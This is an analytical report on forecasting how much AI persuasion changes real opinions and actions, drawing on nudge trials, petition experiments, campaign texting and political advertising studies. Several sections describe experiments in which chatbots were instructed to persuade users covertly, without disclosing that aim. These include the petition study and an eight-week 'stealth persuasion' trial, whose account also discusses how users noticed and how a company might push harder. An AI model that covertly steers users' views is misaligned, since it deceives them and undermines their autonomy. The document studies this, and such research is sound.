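Selective publication accounts for a factor of about 2.2 in the sixfold gap between the effects reported in journals and those found by nudge units. Differences in the nudges, people and settings account for the remaining factor of about 2.8. The publication factor should be close to 1 for a large AI trial. The remaining factor doesn't carry over either, because it partly reflects differences such as the academics' greater use of personal contact.

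Dividing the British average of 9.4 points by six would give 1.6 points. That is far too low an estimate of the change in someone's opinion immediately after a conversation they agreed to have. Several large experiments have measured this change directly, with results mostly between 8 and 16 points on policy issues.

But the right discount could be larger than sixfold. The AI's effect shrank by a factor of nearly seven between the end of the conversation and the follow-up ten months later. Everyone measured had been paid to talk to the AI, so that drop does not account for people who would not do so unpaid.

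## Choosing the outcome: opinions or actions

Nudge trials count how many people pay, enrol or get vaccinated, while most AI persuasion trials measure how strongly people say they agree with a statement. Forecasters cannot multiply an effect on opinion by a fixed factor to get the effect on behaviour, because a message can change what people do without changing what they think, or the reverse. For example, a vaccine reminder with a booking link can raise vaccination without giving any argument for it.

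Even when opinions drive an action, the effect of the same change of opinion can vary greatly with how common the action already is. Suppose people act once their willingness passes a threshold, and willingness follows a bell curve across the population. A message that raises everyone's willingness by 0.15 standard deviations lifts take-up from 50% to 56%, but only from 2% to 2.8%, because few people are close to the threshold when an action is rare. Willingness also depends on time, money and habit, so a change of opinion alone will usually raise take-up by less than this.

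Opinions predict actions better when people will act anyway and only have to choose a side. Someone who always votes and has changed their mind about a candidate will probably vote differently, if the change lasts until election day. A forecast about turnout, donations or protests needs evidence about actions.

### Climate messages that changed opinions

Stanford GSB's *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* describes a megastudy, an experiment that tests many messages at once on the same outcomes. Several messages changed attitudes to climate science and policy among both Democrats and Republicans, but none made people more likely to say they would donate to environmental organisations. A forecaster with only the attitude results would probably have predicted some increase in donations.

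A second megastudy was more encouraging. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages and short exercises on 31,324 Americans, and some increased real donations and letters to politicians. The most effective message was different for each outcome.

| Outcome | Most effective message | Gain over no message |
|---|---|---|
| Public advocacy, such as sharing a video or promising to join a march | Collective action works and feels good | 10 points out of 100 |
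| Writing a letter to a representative | Protecting nature is patriotic | About 6 percentage points, from 41% |
| Donating to an environmental organisation | America's nature is pure and sacred | 7% of the largest possible gift |

The patriotic message was not among the best for any of the broader measures of advocacy, so a campaign that used those measures to choose a message would have missed the one that produced the most letters. The analyses of letters and donations were exploratory, and the top result among 17 messages is always partly due to chance. But Goldwert and colleagues point to a similar pattern in an earlier global megastudy. Writing to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, evoking negative emotions raised sharing on social media the most, and no intervention got people to do more of an effortful tree-planting task.

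People in their control group were also much more willing to promise than to act. Without seeing any message, about 65% committed to attending climate marches, but only 22% signed up for a newsletter and 16% shared a video online.

### The petition experiments

The largest test of whether AI can change actions is *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). It reports two preregistered experiments, from September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 British adults. About 3,200 of them took part in both.

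Each participant rated their support for a real petition and for the organisation behind it. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes with a leading AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling. Afterwards, everyone could open the petition's website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step as having signed.

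| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Sent the study's charity money to the petition's organisation | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 points | – |
| Clicks made to raise money, out of 100 | +2.3 clicks | – |

The effects were smaller when acting required more money or effort. Choosing which charity received the study's money cost participants nothing. When they could give away part of their own bonus of between 50p and £4, the AI raised the average gift by 8p. The AI's small effect on the tedious clicking task was no longer statistically significant once Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues left out the petition on child poverty.

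Two of the four models in the second experiment were new, but the researchers also changed two of the petitions and most of the instructions. The rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points in six months therefore doesn't show how much more persuasive AI became. The instruction to inform people about the issue appeared in both experiments, and its effect on signing rose from about 12 points to 16, so new instructions probably account for some of the overall increase.

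Both figures also come from comparing an appeal with no appeal, so a campaign that already uses canvassers or leaflets would gain less by switching to AI.

### More persuasion did not mean more signatures

The AI's effect on support for the petition was only weakly correlated with its effect on signing. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of instruction) and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. If changed opinions were what made people sign, the versions that changed opinions most should also have won the most signatures.

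Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With 15 versions, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight it runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so there was little variation to predict. And because the correlations compare versions of an AI rather than individuals, the people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

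The results on information are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen instructions. The effects on signing were almost equal, at 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the information strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at winning signatures. Versions that people said taught them more had larger effects on support, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, but no larger effects on signing.

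The sizes of the two effects also suggest that most of the increase in signing came from something other than greater support for the petition. In the second experiment, average support rose by 0.15 standard deviations. In the threshold model above, a shift of that size raises the share of people who act by at most 6 percentage points, but signing rose by 19.7. The rest may come from spending seven minutes with an AI that keeps bringing up the petition, or from feeling awkward about refusing.

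The best single strategy, at 21.2 points, was helping people plan when and how they would sign. Leading them through a series of small commitments came next, at 20.6. Only a combination of all the strategies did better, at 23.7. Nudge units have used prompts to plan for years, so an AI may get the most signatures by patiently using a similar nudge.

This limits what forecasters can infer from the opinion experiments. The finding that AI persuades by supplying many factual claims may not apply to actions. AI's advantage over human persuaders may still hold for actions, since AI also raised more in donations than professional canvassers did, but that result comes from one experiment with one charity.

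### People who already agreed

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also compared people who had supported the petition from the start with everyone else. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not been supporters, while signing rose mainly among the initial supporters. Supporters had less room to move up the opinion scale, but a check suggested this did not explain the difference. The comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

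It does fit the evidence from nudges, which mostly help people do what they already lean towards. In the Californian vaccination trials, for example, reminders worked better for patients who had recently had a flu shot. Someone who supports a petition but has never signed is in much the same position as a patient who wants a vaccine but hasn't booked one.

The effect on a population then depends on how many people agree but have not yet acted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a conversation raises signing by 25 percentage points among supporters and 5 among everyone else. If 40% of people are supporters, the average effect is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 5, or 13 points. If only 10% are, it is 7 points. The same AI would look about half as effective for the less popular cause, so an experiment that used only popular causes would overstate its effect for others.

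In an election, this means AI might do more to get supporters to volunteer, donate or vote than the opinion experiments suggest. Those experiments are more relevant to winning over opponents.

### Paid participants and easy actions

The petition experiments share three limits with most other tests of AI persuasion. The researchers paid people about £12 an hour to take part, the actions were easy, and the chance to act came straight after the conversation.

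People in paid surveys seem unusually willing to act. In Goldwert and colleagues' control group, which received no persuasion, 41% wrote to their representative and 49% donated to an environmental organisation. Few campaigns could expect such rates from the general public. Someone already working through a series of tasks at a computer may treat signing a petition as one more task.

The stakes are often tiny as well. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which compares donation appeals written by AI and by people, participants decided how to divide a $0.10 bonus. Choices about such small sums can still show which appeal works better, but they are a poor guide to how much people would give of their own money.

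Messages can fail to prompt harder actions even when people have a strong reason to act. About a fifth of the American households eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-income workers, do not claim it. In *Can Nudges Increase Take-up of the EITC?*, Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues (2021) report six trials with about a million people, in which they varied the content, design, sender and medium of the messages. They found no evidence that any of the messages led more people to file a tax return or claim the credit.

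Measuring the outcome immediately is less of a problem for signatures, because they don't fade the way opinions do. But it doesn't show how many people would have forgotten to sign if they had planned to do it later.

### AI-written nudges outside surveys

A few trials have tested whether AI messages change everyday behaviour. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent weekly messages to 233 students in Beijing dormitories for five weeks in the winter of 2024–25. One group got a text report on their electricity and hot-water use, and another got the same report as an image. A third got the image plus advice an AI wrote for each student based on their profile, recent use and earlier replies. The table shows how much each group's use fell compared with the four weeks before the messages.

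| | Text report | Image report | Image report with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity saved | 14.1% | 16.0% | 32.4% |
| Hot water saved | 4.3% | 11.5% | 14.1% |

The AI version saved 18.3 percentage points more electricity than the text report (*p* = 0.014) and 9.8 points more hot water (*p* = 0.087). These figures are shares of consumption, so a forecaster cannot compare them with the nudge units' 1.4 points, which are shares of people. The *p*-values imply 95% intervals of roughly 4 to 33 points for electricity and −1 to 21 for hot water.

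The image report is the fairer comparison, because it differed from the AI version only in the advice. Compared with that group, the advice cut electricity use by 16.4 points, which was statistically significant, and hot water use by 2.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that turning off a light is easier than taking a shorter shower.

The electricity estimate is probably too high. The trial was small, and only 169 students remained in the electricity analysis after exclusions for missing data. The 18.3-point effect is about 2.5 standard errors from zero, so selective publication could inflate it a lot. If the true effect were 10 points, about a quarter of trials this size would show a significant saving, and the average estimate in those trials would be 19 points. The advice also cost about $8 per student in AI fees and saved about $2 in utility bills,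 although those fees have since fallen.

The same team had earlier surveyed students about how they would respond to nudges like these, in *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The students' average intention to conserve was 3.79 out of 5 with ordinary feedback and 3.93 with AI advice added. The survey correctly predicted that the advice would help, but nobody could have calculated the electricity savings from a 0.14-point difference in intentions.

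Another trial shows that people can rate a message more highly without acting on it more. *The Effect of AI-based Linguistically Tailored Health Messages on Plant-Based Lunch Choices* reports a two-week experiment with 587 teenagers in the UK and Ireland, in which an AI rewrote health messages in each teenager's style. By the second week, teenagers rated the rewritten messages as more relevant and liked their source more. Receiving messages led to more plant-based lunches over time than receiving none, but the rewriting made no difference, and the data favoured that conclusion by about 8 to 1.

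### A chatbot for property tax appeals

*Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* (Holz, 2026), registered in May 2026, is a trial of a chatbot that helps homeowners appeal their property tax bills. The plan was to mail 45,200 cards directing people to a website. Half would see a version with supporting evidence and a step-by-step guide, and the other half would see the same site with a chatbot added. The main outcome was whether a household filed an appeal on its own.

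The results came out within months. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chatbot raised the filing rate among 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, from 41.4% to 50.5%, a gain of 9.1 points (95% interval about 1 to 17). The researchers reported the same outcome they had registered, so they are less likely to have picked a flattering measure. The gain was smaller among less advantaged households, although that finding is less certain.

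This is some of the best evidence so far that AI can change an action with real consequences, since a successful appeal lowers a household's taxes. But the chatbot was helping people with something they were already considering. The 645 households in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* were 1.4% of the 45,200 that the researchers wrote to, and two in five participating households appealed even without the chatbot. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether AI could interest the other households in an appeal.

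### What governments have tested

There appears to be no published government trial of AI-written letters or reminders. In the closest examples, AI chooses who gets a message or when.

The Australian Taxation Office uses machine learning to spot likely mistakes as people fill in their tax returns, and prompts them to check. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Nudge messaging using real-time analytics at tax time* reports that the office sent over 712,000 prompts for the 2023–24 tax year and protected an estimated 92.6 million Australian dollars in revenue. In a randomised trial, people who got a prompt were 2.5 times as likely to review their return and three times as likely to change it. A forecaster cannot turn those ratios into percentage points without the starting rates. The ratios also compare a well-timed prompt with no prompt, so they don't measure whether it matters who wrote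 the prompt.

*Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (Jeunen and Wheeler, 2025) reports a much larger private trial, which covered 6.4 million users of a tax-filing app. The trial compared the app's usual messages with a system that chose the time, channel and version of each message for each user. Users messaged by the system filed earlier, but by the deadline the two groups had converged, much as payment rates did after the British tax letters. Jeunen and Wheeler work for Aampe, which built the system, and they count earlier filing as a success because it spreads out the workload, but for forecasting how many people file at all, the effect was about zero.

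## Allowing for attention: AI persuasion when nobody is paid to listen

In nearly every experiment on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to discuss the subject the AI will try to persuade them about. Velez and colleagues instead paid people to use a chatbot for whatever they liked. The chatbot argued about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, only when a conversation gave it a chance to bring the subject up. Eight weeks of this changed opinions about a tenth as much as a single conversation in the usual kind of experiment.

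A forecaster who starts from a paid experiment therefore has to estimate both reach (the share of the target population that receives the message) and how much less persuasive the message is when people come across it in passing.

### The eight-week experiment

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, so that people could use it in place of ChatGPT or Claude. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. In August 2026, after at least four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 active users entered the experiment.

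The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In the stealth persuasion group (1,422 people), the chatbot argued against each person's existing view of basic income, at most once per conversation and without disclosing its aim. The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without the hidden aim. The overt persuasion group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot, but during the final survey they had one conversation devoted to changing their view of basic income. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

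| Effect on views of basic income (95% interval) | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on a yes-or-no vote | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It passed the one-sided test the researchers had preregistered (*p* = 0.025), but a two-sided test, which allows for the arguments backfiring, would put it right at the usual threshold. The researchers also asked one of their three questions every week, and they detected no effect in any week and no sign of growth.

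The tenfold gap in standard deviations is safer to use than the apparent twentyfold gap in the vote figures. The 1-point vote estimate is too imprecise to support a ratio, because its interval runs from a small backfire to almost a fifth of the overt effect.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The gap has two main parts. The smaller is that many people never received the message. Assignment to the stealth group raised the share who encountered the chatbot's argument by only 51 percentage points, so limited reach accounts for a factor of about two. Among the people reached, the effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the overt effect, so a weaker message accounts for a factor of about five.

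Reach would probably have been lower in ordinary use. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and by the end 60% had seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace of about 32 new people a week, the final share would have been between 35% and 40%, and limited reach would have reduced the effect by a factor of about three.

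The factor of five has at least two causes. One is length, since the sentences about basic income in a typical stealth conversation came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one. Another is delay, since the researchers measured the overt effect immediately, but a passing remark in a stealth conversation could be weeks old by the final survey. To examine the role of delay, Velez and colleagues looked at people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the survey.

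| Whose opinions | Effect (SD) | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned one overt conversation | 0.36 | – |
| People reached by stealth persuasion, with an opening in the past day | 0.14 | 2.6 times |
| All people reached by stealth persuasion | 0.068 | 2.1 times |
| Everyone assigned to stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 2.0 times |

On these figures, a weaker message, fading and limited reach each removed a little more than half of the remaining effect. The split between the first two is only suggestive, because people who had talked about money or work the day before may differ from everyone else, and the 0.14 has a standard error of 0.05. Even the 0.068 has an interval from 0.00 to 0.136, so the weaker message and fading together could have reduced the effect by a factor as low as 2.6 or much higher than five.

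An earlier test on the same service gives a better idea of what attention adds. In July, the researchers paid the 4,423 enrolled users to discuss social media with the chatbot. It argued to half of them, without disclosing its aim, that social media is good for mental health, and gave the rest a balanced account. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24), five times the later stealth effect. Both persuasion attempts were hidden, so secrecy alone cannot explain the weak result on basic income. The gap between the groups was 0.10 three weeks later and only 0.03 by the final survey, about nine weeks after the test ended. The comparison is rough because the subject was different and the researchers had not preregistered this test.

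More mentions might not have helped much. Velez and colleagues used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78. The effect was no larger in the first group, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as the whole stealth effect.

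The effect of stealth persuasion also depends on how well the chatbot's case fits into conversations about something else. Stealth persuasion moved opponents of basic income toward it by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters away from it by 0.022. The overt conversation moved supporters more than opponents, by 0.42 against 0.22, so supporters were not harder to persuade. In the stealth conversations, the chatbot had fewer natural openings to argue against basic income than for it, and when it did argue against, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits.

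### What users noticed, and what the experiment leaves out

People in the stealth group were somewhat more likely than the control group to think that the chatbot was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 each). Their trust in it did not fall detectably, and they sent about as many messages. But the researchers were paying them to keep using it, so the experiment could not measure how many customers a real company would lose.

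A chatbot that argued more forcefully would probably drive more users away. People rated the overt chatbot 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a chatbot that talked about autumn. A company that wanted a larger effect would therefore risk being caught by its own users or by outsiders who compare the chatbot's answers over time.

Some features of the experiment probably made stealth persuasion more effective than it would usually be. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in talk about jobs, money and AI. On their service, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday money and work in another 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. They also paid people to talk to the chatbot often, and the new home page suggested economic topics.

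Other features of the study worked against persuasion. The chatbot's arguments were brief, and the researchers changed only its instructions, whereas a determined company could train a model to persuade. Users had known the service for only a few weeks, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive information. The researchers dropped a survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, so we don't know how long either effect lasted.

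Because of these limits, 0.034 doesn't suit every case. It is a good starting estimate for a restrained, undisclosed attempt to change opinion on one policy through a general-purpose chatbot, but a campaign that contacts voters directly needs a different estimate.

### Replies to campaign texts

During the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used AI to text with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. A campaign with few volunteers can therefore talk to far more people, if those people reply.

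Few people listen to AI persuasion when they aren't paid to. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that the programme ran for less than three weeks.

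| Approach | People or texts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Emails inviting voters to the paid field experiment | 4.97 million people | 0.09% enrolled |
| AI texts before the Wisconsin election | 1.1 million people | 0.9% replied |
| AI texts by one firm, Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 0.8% to 1.2% led to a conversation |

In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at Vector Political gives a higher reply rate, 5% to 10%, and estimates that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. The two sets of figures could both be right if the firm texted each person several times, because the lower reply rate is per text and the higher one is per person. Forecasters who use a reply rate need to know which kind it is.

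A more persuasive AI would do little to raise these rates, because a person usually writes the first text and the AI takes over only once the voter answers. Many voters have also stopped reading campaign texts, and Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that phones now filter some of these texts out of the main inbox.

If the 10,000 Wisconsin conversations each had the 21-point effect of the overt conversation about basic income, which is a very generous assumption, they would change about 2,100 votes, or 0.2% of the people texted. A more plausible 5-point effect would change about 500 votes. The true number could be smaller, since some replies were probably complaints or came from people who already supported Taylor. A change of this size could decide a very close race, but Taylor won easily.

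Counting replies also misses anyone who read the first text and changed their mind, or remembered to vote, without answering. To measure the whole effect, a campaign would have to leave a random group of voters untexted and later compare them with the voters it texted. None of these accounts describes such a comparison.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

A low reply rate matters less if each attempt is cheap. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that changing one person's vote, including the cost of reaching people, takes $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. These figures are as reported in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026).

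For $1 million, a campaign would therefore persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people with AI, compared with 10,000 without it. That gain is useful but small for a technology that makes the conversation itself almost free, probably because the campaign still has to pay to find voters and get them to talk.

Better models could lower the cost further. The estimate accompanied experiments in which chatbots were no more persuasive than a good video, and newer chatbots have since been more persuasive than campaign advertisements. If a chatbot became 50% more persuasive and reaching people cost the same, the range would fall to between $32 and $50. The cost would fall much further if people came to the chatbot on their own initiative, but it would rise if the campaign counted only people who still held their new opinion on election day.

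### The argument from missing effects

Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from real events. AI now beats expert human persuaders in experiments, and any campaign or intelligence agency can use it, so its effects should be visible in elections and online. Tadepalli finds no sign of them, and concludes that success in experiments depends on participants having volunteered their attention.

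The main evidence comes from the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This step is weak because a polling error combines every influence that the polls missed with mistakes in the polls themselves. If AI had gained Republicans half a point and everything else had moved the result 4.5 points towards Democrats, the polls would have been wrong by the same four points. Advertisements that ran before the last polls would not show up in the error, since those polls would already include their effect. AI could also have changed many votes in both directions, because Democrats used it too, as in Wisconsin, and the effects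 of two equally effective campaigns would cancel out in the total.

Comparing many races would not help much. Suppose polls typically miss the margin between the candidates by five points, in either direction, and that 15 campaigns use AI while 15 similar ones do not. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is 5 × √(1/15 + 1/15), or 1.8 points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 5 points. Even on the generous assumption above, the Wisconsin texts would have moved the margin by only 0.4 points among the people texted.

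Most of the experiments that impressed Tadepalli involved conversations, so advertisements are also the wrong test of their findings. Many AI-generated advertisements presumably replaced ones that people would otherwise have made. Using AI might then save money without changing any votes, even if both kinds of advertisement worked.

Tadepalli's evidence on foreign propaganda is more relevant to attention. In its first report on covert operations that used its models, OpenAI rated the spread of five operations on a six-point scale, and none scored above 2. Those operations failed to find an audience, so we can learn little from them about what would have happened if they had. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches, and the most successful ones may be harder to catch.

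The lack of visible effects rules out the most dramatic forecasts, because a lasting, one-sided shift of 10 or 15 points across a whole electorate would be hard to miss. But an effect of half a point would look the same as no effect, and that is the range that matters for most forecasts.

The field experiment, published eight days after Tadepalli's essay, is much better evidence that attention limits AI persuasion. It also shows that attention involves more than reach. Changes to the home page nearly doubled the number of people who came across basic income, but their opinions shifted only a fifth as much as those of people who had a whole conversation about it. A company can reach more people by redesigning a page, but getting them to stay with an argument for several minutes is harder.

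### When people ask about politics themselves

Attention is less of an obstacle when the user brings up the subject. How often users bring up politics depends on what counts as political and how close an election is, as the figures for US conversations with Claude show.

| Period in 2026 | Politics | Elections or voting |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | About 0.5% (narrow definition) | – |
| One week in late September | 5.75% (broad definition) | 0.51% |
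| Election Day | About 10% (broad definition) | More than 5% |

The spring figure comes from Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which ranks politics 66th among 189 topics, level with home furnishing. In states that held primaries in May, the share rose by about 20% compared with states that voted later. The September figures come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), and the Election Day figures from its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The increase from 0.5% to 5.75% mostly reflects the broader definition, which includes public policy and social issues. But the share of conversations about elections did rise tenfold within six weeks, from 0.51% to more than 5%.

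These are shares of conversations, but a forecaster needs the share of people, which the field experiment helps estimate. People in the stealth group had about 65 conversations each, and basic income came up in 3.4% of them. If those mentions had been spread at random, about 90% of people would have seen at least one, but only 60% did, because some people talk about the economy much more than others. At the September rate, the same calculation gives someone who has 65 conversations at most a 28% chance of discussing elections. The true share of people who do so is probably well below 28%, since political conversations are likely to cluster among people who follow politics. Velez and colleagues expect those people to have the firmest views.

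Few users ask a chatbot to decide for them. In September, about 25 of the 250,000 conversations that Anthropic analysed (about 0.01%) included a request for advice on how to vote. Free Systems found that 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

But Anthropic found that during the midterms, people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures than in prominent contests. Even a voter who follows national politics closely may know nothing about a candidate for county judge. A voter who asks a chatbot about that race has chosen to pay attention and has no firm opinion to defend. If they vote soon afterwards, the effect will have had little time to fade. If a chatbot favoured one side in those answers, a tenfold discount would probably be too large. The field experiment did not test that situation.

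## Deciding whether letters are the right comparison for conversations

A forecaster who starts from the nudge units' average of 1.4 percentage points assumes that a letter about an unpaid bill is a reasonable guide to a conversation about politics. The main alternative is political campaigns, which also approach people who never asked for their opinion. Researchers have tested campaigns in dozens of field experiments and found effects ranging from almost nothing to several percentage points, so the choice of reference class can change the forecast as much as any later correction.

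### Why nudges may make AI look too strong

A government letter has authority behind it, while a chatbot that argues about immigration can't penalize people who disagree. A tax office knows what the reader owes and can charge interest or send bailiffs, and warnings of penalties were among the most effective tax messages.

Most government requests are also in the reader's interest. Service members who re-enrolled in the savings plan kept saving for retirement, and patients who booked a vaccine got some protection against a dangerous disease. Someone who changes their mind about the minimum wage usually doesn't benefit personally.

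Many readers of government letters already meant to comply, and no organisation was urging them not to. In an election, both sides try to persuade voters at once, and some voters have supported the same party for decades. So 1.4 points could be too high a starting estimate for contested questions.

### Why nudges may make AI look too weak

A chatbot can respond to a reader's objection, such as that a basic income would make people stop working, whereas the writer of a letter has to anticipate it. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. Raising the nudge average by even 52% gives only about 2.1 points, so the ability to reply does not by itself rule out letters as a comparison.

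Repetition could matter more with AI assistants than with letters. A letter arrives once or twice, but many people use an assistant every day, and it can return to a subject with a different argument.

An AI can also learn from its results much faster than a government can. To improve a letter, somebody has to write a new version, test it and get the agency to adopt it. American cities adopted a tested nudge after only 27% of their trials. A company can train a model on conversations that changed people's minds and give the new version to every user at once.

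### What political campaigns achieve

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new studies. Together they tested letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements from real American campaigns, and usually measured which candidate people supported. In the new experiments, canvassers visited both groups and gave the control group an unrelated message, so the comparison included only people who had opened the door.

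In the last two months before a general election, campaign contact raised a candidate's share of the vote by 0.13 percentage points among the people it reached. Kalla and Broockman translate this into one persuaded voter in 800, or one in 175 at the most optimistic. Opposing campaigns cannot have cancelled out a larger effect, because they didn't know which voters were in the treatment or control group.

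Earlier contact looked more effective at first, raising support by about 2 points when researchers measured the effect immediately, but they could detect no effect when they measured again later. In Ohio in 2016, canvassers raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by roughly 6 points in late August, but the gain had disappeared by election day. The same canvassing in the autumn had no detectable effect even at first.

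Effects on policy opinions may last longer. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, a chatbot's effect on attitudes to immigration lasted no better than the effect of the teacher's video. After five weeks, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained, compared with 56% of the video's.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that voters in a general election can rely on party labels and have already heard the main arguments. Where party labels don't help, contact had larger estimated effects of 3.2 points on ballot measures and 4.5 points in primaries, although the interval for primaries includes zero. If this explanation is right, AI's advantage over human persuaders would probably be smaller in general elections, because it seems to come from supplying information and these voters already have most of the information they want.

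In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 real campaign advertisements on 34,000 Americans who had agreed to watch them. They ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. The advertisements moved opinions of the candidates by 0.049 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by a statistically insignificant 0.7 percentage points. The effects varied little between parties, states or types of advertisement.

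On a 100-point scale, the change in opinion would be about 1.2 points. Lin and colleagues tested a pro-Harris chatbot that moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, about three times as much, though that figure covers only people who favored the opposing candidate.

Inattention can't explain the small effects, since over 90% of the people assigned to an advertisement remembered seeing one. The subject of the advertisements is a better explanation. Nearly everyone had an opinion of Donald Trump, but few people have thought much about college fees for immigrants, and an advertisement about those fees changed the share of supporters by 13.5 points in the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le.

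Coppock and colleagues' results also show how selective publication could have misled readers. Only four of their estimates for candidate favourability are significant, and three of those are in the wrong direction. If journals had published only these four, readers would have concluded that advertisements have large effects and often backfire.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect of many advertisements. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and removed all political advertisements from some of their feeds for the last six weeks of the campaign. The Facebook control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on votes, turnout, donations or opinions of the candidates.

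One reason is that campaigns mostly advertised to their own supporters. Of the presidential advertisements on Facebook, 46% asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade. The advertisements may still have been worth buying, since each cost a few cents and even an effect too small to detect could justify that. Allcott and colleagues estimate a gain of 14 net votes per $1,000, with an interval from about −1 to 30, while an earlier study of television found about six votes per $1,000.

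### Comparing campaigns with nudges

The table puts the averages in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the campaign results.

| Message and outcome | People included | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge-unit message: taking the requested action | Everyone assigned | 1.4 |
| Campaign contact in the last two months of a general election: vote | People reached | 0.13 (−0.29 to 0.55) |
| Personal contact only, with the new studies: vote | People reached | 0.58 (−0.50 to 1.66) |
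| Earlier contact, measured immediately: vote | People reached | 2.13 (−0.20 to 4.45) |
| Earlier contact, measured later: vote | People reached | −0.59 (−2.52 to 1.35) |
| Contact about a ballot measure: vote | People reached | 3.23 (1.44 to 5.03) |
| Contact in a primary: vote | People reached | 4.51 (−1.40 to 10.42) |
| One or two presidential advertisements in a survey: voting intention | Everyone assigned | 0.7 (−0.7 to 2.1) |
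| Six weeks of Facebook advertisements: vote for own party | Everyone assigned | 1.0 (−0.1 to 2.1) |

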